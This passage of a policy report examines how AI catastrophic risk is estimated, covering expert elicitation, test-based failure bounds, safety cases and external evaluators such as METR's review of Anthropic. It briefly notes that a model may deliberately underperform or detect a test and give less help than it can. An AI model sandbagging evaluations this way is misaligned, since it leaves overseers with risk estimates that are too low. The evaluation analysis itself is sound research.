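| Attempts a year | 3 to 30 | 1.5% to 14% | 15 to 150 |
| Success per attempt | 0.05% to 5% | 0.5% to 40% | 5 to 500 |
| Deaths per success | 100 to 10,000 | 4.9% throughout | 5 to 500 |

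Doubling any input doubles the expected deaths, so the least certain input adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. Here the success rate and the death toll matter equally for expected deaths. The success rate matters most for the chance of a catastrophe, and the death toll doesn't affect that chance as long as the toll stays above the legal minimum.

The estimate also depends on each group's chance of success without AI. If that chance were already 0.4%, the same model would add only 10 expected deaths a year instead of 40.

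### The six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed this calculation into a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario, with the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the steps an attempt must complete and the damage from a success.
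3. Estimate every figure for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI model can do, usually its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a total, including their uncertainty.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

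The choice of scenarios limits what the total can prove. Standard lists of attackers, targets and attack types yield 560 possible combinations, and the researchers modelled nine. They favoured attacks that have happened before, so they may have missed new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that many current methods produce only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that the risk exceeds a legal limit but not that it is below the limit, which is what a developer seeking to release a model wants to prove.

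The third step usually starts from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in the past. The rate can vary greatly depending on the source of the count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two figures for the cost of cybercrime. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, while a recent estimate of worldwide damage is $500 billion a year. The worldwide estimate includes unreported losses and spending on defence, and has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

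Murray and colleagues found an easy way to check whether a reviewer reads such figures critically. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 baseline probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but any auditor could repeat the test.

### Breaking the path into stages

Few experts can say whether an attack has a 0.1% or a 0.5% chance of success. They can more easily judge one stage at a time. The figures from the first example might break down like this:

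| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the attack | 50% | 80% |
| Obtain the materials | 20% | 25% |
| Make the weapon | 5% | 12.5% |
| Deliver it | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Each probability is conditional on the attackers having completed the earlier stages. If the experts keep to that condition, multiplying the four figures gives the correct overall probability. The result will be too low if they picture an average group at every stage, because a group skilled enough to make a weapon is also more likely than most to deliver it.

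The breakdown also shows where help from AI matters. A model that made planning certain to succeed but did nothing else would only double the overall chance, to 0.2%. A model can therefore score high on tests of knowledge and increase the risk only slightly, as long as the practical stages remain difficult.

Attackers may have several ways through a stage. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), with another factor for each further route. If a second route to the materials also has a 20% chance of working, the chance of obtaining them without AI rises from 20% to 36%, and the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.18%. An estimator who lists only the most obvious route will underestimate the risk.

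Finer stages are easier to match to a benchmark, but Murray and colleagues warn against dividing them too finely. Experts judging a narrow step may each imagine a different kind of attack, and their combined answers may then not match any attack that could happen.

### Asking experts

Benchmark scores don't translate directly into probabilities of real-world harm, so the six-step method has experts estimate those probabilities one benchmark task at a time. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to develop a certain kind of malware if that task were the hardest the model could reliably complete.

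The researchers used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them.
2. The experts compare their answers and reasons in a discussion with a facilitator.
3. Each expert privately revises the estimates.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates.

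Having people answer privately first keeps the most senior or talkative person from setting the figure for everyone. Asking for a range and a confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The procedure is laborious. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Their ransomware scenario had ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates, then revised them. Some answers still contained mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability on one input. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This disagreement about quantities grew with the capability of the hypothetical model, so it was greatest for the models that most concern legislators.

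The team also tried a cheaper substitute, asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the model's. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a developer that wanted a low estimate would have a reason to prefer the simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, since it uses AI models to estimate the danger of AI models.

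How organisers combine experts' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000. If the legal limit were 1 in 500, the choice of average would determine whether the estimate exceeded it. A regulator should therefore specify the method in advance and ask to see the individual answers.

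### Combining the estimates and stating the uncertainty

Researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each input from the experts' ranges and calculates the result. The spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is, whereas multiplying everyone's best guesses gives only a single figure. Researchers can use the spread to make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

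The simulation can correct for vague inputs but not for connections between inputs that have been left out. Suppose an AI model has two safeguards that each fail against 1 in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail against 1 in 10,000. If half of the attempts that defeat the first also defeat the second, both fail against 1 in 200. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating the connections is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

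Murray and colleagues acknowledge two other reasons why their totals may be too low. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they can miss rare events that cause most of the damage. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its scores will also be too low.

In the cyber study, the team estimated a higher risk with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The inputs also went out of date quickly. At the time, a leading model could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks the team used. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

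An estimator can report a range, such as "0.5% to 40% a year, most likely about 5%", or use broad bands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Estimators can also build several risk models with different assumptions and compare them. If the models disagree on the total risk but all rank the same safeguard first, a company knows which safeguard to add, though not whether the remaining risk is below a legal limit.

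### A cyber estimate and its inputs

Anterola and colleagues used the six-step method as the basis for thresholds that could apply to every AI company. Their cyber estimate covers how much extra damage Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would cause each year if anyone could use it through a public online service.

They start from the $500 billion estimate of worldwide damage and divide it among ten types of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in damage per success, which comes to $100 billion. They then assume that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed. That is 5,000 × 60% × $4 million, or $12 billion in extra damage. The extra damage from all ten types adds up to $67.9 billion a year.

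| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide damage without AI | $500 billion a year | Published estimate |
| Division among ten attack types | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Authors' choice, made to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Authors' assumption |
| Success rate in sophisticated attacks on companies | 60% | 6 completed runs out of 10 in a simulated network |
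| Success rate in other attacks | 0.1% to 30% | Authors' assumption |
| Effect of restricting access | From almost no exposure to twice that of public access | Authors' assumption |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | None | Authors' assumption |

The authors acknowledge all this and call the figures illustrative. Even the 60% success rate, which looks like the firmest AI-specific input, comes from ten runs, which are consistent with any rate from about 26% to 88%. That range alone would put the $12 billion anywhere from $5 billion to $18 billion. The authors also calculated the success rate by multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4%, and they leave the sevenfold gap unresolved. Using the lower rate would cut the damage from sophisticated attacks on companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

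The total would then fall by less than a quarter, to about $52 billion, because 73% of the original figure comes from simpler crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still have an estimate of $49.9 billion. Most of the original figure therefore reflects an assumption that AI adds 10% to 20% more attempts at ordinary cybercrime, and only about a quarter depends on how Mythos Preview performed in the simulated attack.

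The estimate could be too high or too low. Defenders use AI too, and if that prevented three quarters of the extra damage from simpler crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But the calculation applies the higher success rate only to the additional attempts. If existing attackers' success rate against large companies also rose from 50% to 60%, those attacks alone would add $20 billion.

The authors put most weight on a modest conclusion, that public access would cause more than $1 billion in extra damage a year. This holds even with the lowest plausible figure for worldwide damage, which lowers the total to $13.6 billion. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because the law requires $1 billion in damage from a single incident and their total comes mostly from many small ones.

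Their estimate for access limited to vetted customers is much weaker. It comes to $0.32 billion a year, but only because they assume that vetting and monitoring remove more than 99% of the exposure. They present this as a target for auditors to check.

Under the proposed threshold, stronger safeguards would apply once a model can complete the whole simulated attack, with a fixed computing budget and a number of runs set in advance. The threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It requires a confidence interval that excludes zero, but a single completed run always satisfies that. The rule is clear, outsiders can check it, and it measures capability instead of likelihood.

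### Why the biological evidence is too thin

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological attacks and decided against giving a number. In the cyber case, an estimator can compare attempts, success rates and damage with records of real crimes, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three inputs are hypothetical. Later crime figures may reveal an error in a cyber estimate, while an error in a biological estimate could go unnoticed for decades.

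The tests cover the early stages of the path better than the later ones. AI models score close to the maximum on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. The later stages depend more on physical work and hands-on skill, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with those stages.

Anthropic has come closest to testing the whole path, by comparing the plans that people write with and without a model. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that the company had set as a warning sign. A later model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. The later model may also have detected the test and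 given less help than it could.

The paper argues that the difficulty of the physical stages protects the public only while it lasts, and cites evidence that laboratory automation and AI design tools are already reducing it. It recommends that a panel of experts estimate a range for each stage, with and without AI, before any threshold is set.

Others have given conditional numbers. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI increased the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. An estimate of this kind is useful even if nobody can check it, because it makes clear what evidence would change the answer. A developer covered by SB 53 that declines to give a number still has to decide whether the risk is material, and it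 will rely on an unwritten estimate that nobody else can challenge.

### What clean tests can prove

Repeated tests can supply some inputs, such as how often a safeguard fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, as in the CV example, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such test runs would be clean.

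Stricter limits require many more trials. Showing that a rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. A developer can't restore the old bound by fixing that failure and rerunning the same tests, because it now knows the questions.

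The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers write 100 harmful requests and reword each one 30 times, for a total of 3,000 trials. If a model nearly always treats the rewordings of a request alike, those trials provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the upper bound is closer to 3 in 100.

The bound also doesn't apply to conditions that the testers left out. If 1% of real requests are in an untested language, and the safeguard fails on 20% of those, the overall failure rate is at least 2 in 1,000, twice the bound. Attackers make this worse by looking for such gaps. Even without a gap, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting through.

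A long period without an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the same formula, thirty years without a particular kind of attack rules out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 10%.

### Fixing the acceptable failure rate first

Article 9 of the EU AI Act lets providers choose the thresholds for their own tests. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose that a public authority instead set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer would then test the system and receive a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate was within the limit. After a significant update, the developer would have to test the system again.

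Their testing method is meant to detect failures too rare to appear in the sample. For an image classifier, testers take a picture that the system labels correctly and alter it slightly many times. Each time, they record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. They then fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to these scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The method needs no access to a system's internal workings. In a comparison on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it came within 1% of the exact answer.

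The method is a poor fit for language models. When testers add random typing errors to text, the scores often don't follow a normal curve, so the formal guarantee doesn't hold, even if the estimate happens to be accurate. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and any conditions outside the declared range. The method therefore doesn't cover most of the catastrophic risks in American law, which typically involve someone trying to misuse a model.

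Their main example, an automatic braking system, is also less practical than it looks. They set the limit at one failure in a billion hours and calculate the margin of error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Using that formula to measure a rate to within one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2 billion billion samples. The limit is also per hour, while the failure rate is per altered image, so a regulator would need to convert one into the other.

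The stronger part of the proposal is its division of labour, because an authority that sets the limit publicly has to defend it to the people who bear the risk. Legislators could adopt this division with any sound testing method.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the four-stage attack, a developer might claim that its model gives no real help with making the weapon, and support this with three other claims: the tests cover the relevant skills, the testers brought out the model's full abilities, and the model did not hide what it could do. Each would need its own evidence. Critics can then attack the weakest claim, which is harder to do with a single percentage.

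A risk model follows events from a cause to possible harms, while a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and works back to the support for it. Starting from the conclusion makes it easy to leave out dangers that don't fit the argument. Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or estimate likelihood, and they recommend using the results of risk models as evidence in safety cases.

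A safety case that rests on many claims requires high confidence in each one. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of every claim. In practice the claims are seldom independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

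A safety case fits a duty of reasonable care well, because a court can examine how carefully the developer argued and tested. It fits a likelihood trigger less well, because concluding that "the risk is not material" means comparing a probability with a limit, and the developer may not state either.

### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Mixing units | A yearly total appears beside a limit for a single incident, or a rate per image beside a rate per hour |
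| Counting only reported cases | The base rate comes from complaints or court records, with no allowance for unreported harm |
| Blaming AI for the whole risk | There is no estimate of the same harm without the model |
| Treating a test score as a real success rate | The same percentage appears in both places, with no adjustment for real conditions |
| Relying on an outgrown test | All the leading models score close to 100% |
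| Assuming independence | Several moderate probabilities multiply to a tiny one, with no explanation of why the failures are unrelated |
| Counting an obstacle twice | Two stages can fail for the same reason, and both probabilities include it |
| Leaving out unlisted routes | The listed routes account for the whole risk, with nothing added for others |
| Working backwards from a total | The inputs add up exactly to a published figure, and changing one means changing another |
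| False precision | The answer has three significant figures, although one input could be wrong by a factor of ten |

Assuming that safeguards are independent, leaving out routes to harm, and counting only reported cases all tend to make an estimate too low, so these errors don't reliably cancel out. A developer hoping to release a model has little reason to look for them.

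## Choosing who makes the estimate

A legislature that adopts a likelihood trigger must also choose who estimates the likelihood, and every candidate has a weakness. Experience in other fields suggests that how estimators are hired and paid can change their estimates a great deal, even when the same people do the work.

### Five candidates

The developer has a strong claim to make the first estimate. Its staff can test a model months before release, with safeguards on or off, and they know things that no outsider would think to ask about. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Even the company took eleven months to notice the gap, and it then revised an earlier risk rating for the worse, according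 to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outsider would probably never have found the gap. But a developer gains from a low estimate, and it can reach one without lying if it searches less hard once the answer suits it.

An evaluator paid by the developer can bring experience from several companies and see trade secrets under contract. When it errs, it is usually too lenient. Suppose its income comes equally from five developers. Losing one of them over a harsh estimate would cut that income by a fifth. But if it calls a risk of 1 in 100 a year negligible, there is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen in the next ten years to expose the mistake.

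A public body can compare several companies, and it answers, at least indirectly, to the people who bear the risk. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and officials have biases of their own. A regulator has reason to estimate high if it expects blame for a disaster but none for delaying a useful product, and to estimate low if the government has told it to promote the industry.

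Courts hear both sides, can order companies to hand over records, and have to give reasons. They are better at checking someone else's estimate than at making their own. In the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the agency's limit without calculating the risk itself. Judges also see only the disputes people bring, and each side chooses experts who support its case.

Forecasters and insurers have no product to release. Forecasters can build a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within months, but that record is weak evidence of how well they estimate disasters that may never happen. They also work mostly from public information. Insurers pay when they are wrong, so they have good reason to estimate carefully, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a catastrophe would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the expected harm is $50 million a year. An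 insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million expects to pay only $500,000 a year, so its premium reflects about 1% of the harm.

Insurers can also decline to make an estimate. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers excluded terrorism from commercial policies, and Congress created a federal backstop the next year. A law that relied on insurers to price AI catastrophes would need a plan in case they refused to cover them.

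### Engineers and managers at NASA

People who work for the same developer may disagree about how likely an outcome is, so there may be no single "developer's estimate." The physicist Richard Feynman found such a disagreement at NASA when he served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger disaster. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

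The managers could have checked their figure against past launches. The safety officer for the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Greater care might make a crewed vehicle several times safer than that, but it would have to be about 4,000 times safer to match the managers' figure.

Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers were much closer, but they may have been too optimistic about the early flights, since NASA's analysts later put the risk on those flights at roughly 1 in 10.

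The managers and engineers belonged to the same programme and could have seen the same test results, but the managers also had a launch schedule to defend. Feynman suggested that the managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to secure funding, or might have sincerely believed it was that reliable because they communicated so badly with their engineers. A legislature could guard against both problems by requiring a developer to submit its technical staff's estimates, including any it rejected when settling on a final figure. This is only one failure, though, and there are no inquiries into cases where engineers overestimated the risk.

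### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator's help.

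They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent independent technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements;
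- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

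The researchers made the changes as a package, so nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. This matters for AI because repeating a measurement works only for things that can already be measured. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model completes a cyberattack, but it cannot yet measure how many attacks will occur over the next ten years. The Gujarat reforms are therefore better suited to checking the evidence behind an estimate than to checking the estimate itself.

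Partial checking can be effective. If a regulator reran a random tenth of an evaluator's tests, an evaluator that falsified ten results would have a 65% chance of being caught. Randomly assigning evaluators to companies would be harder, because only a few organisations can properly test a frontier model and several already have ties to the companies, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors.

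### Who pays for credit ratings

Bond ratings are closer to AI risk estimates, because a rating is also a judgement about the likelihood of a future loss. Investors originally bought the ratings. Around 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds instead, but the two largest agencies switched at different times. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared those two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

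The higher ratings may have been right and the investor-paid ones too harsh. The mortgage crisis gave clearer evidence of error. The US commission that investigated it found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly because issuers paid for the ratings, but the agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide. An estimate of AI risk contains the same error if it assumes that a model's safeguards fail independently.

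Credit rating agencies had long argued that selling good ratings would hurt their business, because investors would stop trusting them. That argument works best when an agency rates many small clients and bad ratings come to light quickly. But a handful of banks arranged most of the mortgage deals, so losing one meant losing a lot of revenue, and years could pass before a bad rating became obvious. An evaluator of frontier models has even fewer potential clients, and its errors may take even longer to show.

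### How much risk companies say they will accept

An outside evaluator also needs a limit to compare the estimate with. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, that limit comes mainly from the developer's own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They expected a company to set the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then to choose measurable warning signs and safeguards to keep the risk below that level.

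Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

The study grades written promises, but a company may act more carefully than its framework requires. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took their standard from earlier work by some of them, which drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Critics could reasonably call that standard too demanding for a young field. The finding on risk tolerance is still hard to dismiss, because an outsider cannot show that a company has exceeded its limit if the company has not stated how much risk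 it accepts. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies judge their risk relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the whole industry.

The companies had weak internal checks too. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. NASA's experience suggests that these checks matter, because an engineer with a higher estimate needs to be able to take it to someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

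### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk estimates have had unusually close outside scrutiny. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of the company's risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", faults that a reviewer who checked only the final rating would have missed. Other evidence, including their own tests, persuaded METR's reviewers.

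Anthropic's next report, in August, raised a question about a numerical threshold in the company's safety policy, the one for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. The threshold is for the speed of research, not the probability of harm, but the case shows what happens when a developer estimates its own distance from a limit.

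In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's finding that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

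METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public figure of "less than two" was consistent with its central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

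METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

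The published part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so these scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which is relevant to the policy's second condition, and they called that judgement substantially uncertain too.

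METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers accelerate their own AI R&D. That is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build powerful models could increase the risk under review. Withholding the evidence also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Brinsa reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

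Anthropic then changed its position quickly. At the start of November, it said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

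Because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without admitting that its August estimate was wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the same evidence showed that the company had already crossed the threshold. The episode shows that a number in a policy leaves room for argument when the company chooses which evidence to apply to it. The timing doesn't prove that METR's findings caused the change.

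Before the assessment, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already argued that METR could not act as a check at all. METR has few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and it has acknowledged that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The parts dropped from the November assessment give this argument some support. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. It also reports that one METR team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

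Gyges's conclusion is still too strong. METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic, and it told readers where evidence was missing. A captured evaluator would probably have avoided both. But METR couldn't make Anthropic answer a question or release a document, and only a law could give it that power.

### The UK institute's check on OpenAI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, checked a different kind of judgement in December 2026. OpenAI had rated the cyber abilities of two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical". The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

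This test is good evidence about the models' capability. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was only $168. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore doesn't measure how likely a criminal would be to get through a real company's defences or past OpenAI's safeguards.

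The institute also didn't have to correct a company that had estimated too low. A "Critical" rating brings scrutiny, so OpenAI had more reason to play it down than to exaggerate it. A public body faces a harder test when it must decide whether to publish a result that contradicts a reassuring rating from a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did something close to that with Anthropic, but had to leave out most of its best evidence. The institute could describe its test in detail because it had built the network itself and didn't need the developer's records.

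The two cases suggest dividing the work between public bodies and evaluators with inside access. Public bodies can build and run standard capability tests, which they can describe openly without revealing much about a developer's methods. Evaluators with inside access can examine what those tests miss, such as unreleased models, weak monitoring or a sentence in a public risk report that does not match the private version.

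### Selection, access, publication and liability

The arrangements so far differ in who controls each step:

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Measurements at the plant | Report to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central pool | The same, with repeat measurements | Report to the regulator |
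| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Agreement between the two | METR's own funds; Anthropic gave free model use | Internal data and interviews, but Anthropic could refuse requests | METR, after redactions by Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Staff placed inside the company | No agreed standard |
| UK institute and OpenAI | Government body | Taxpayers | The models, with safeguards off | The institute |

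The arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, comes closest to the old Gujarat system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding product, so a dispute could damage both business relationships. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

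A legislature could charge each developer a fee, pool the money, and have a public office assign the work. Illinois took a smaller step by forbidding developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result. That rule prevents open bribes, but an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. Evaluators can also avoid being paid by developers by relying on donations. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. A donor-funded evaluator may still want to please its donors, some of whom may expect it to find danger, so its work needs checking too.

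Outside evaluators have gained access to AI companies faster than they have gained independence from them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's announcement compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fails on one point, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

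Rights to publish have changed too. Anthropic could still have vetoed a review published on 20 October, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Under the new terms it has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November assessment followed a looser rule, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

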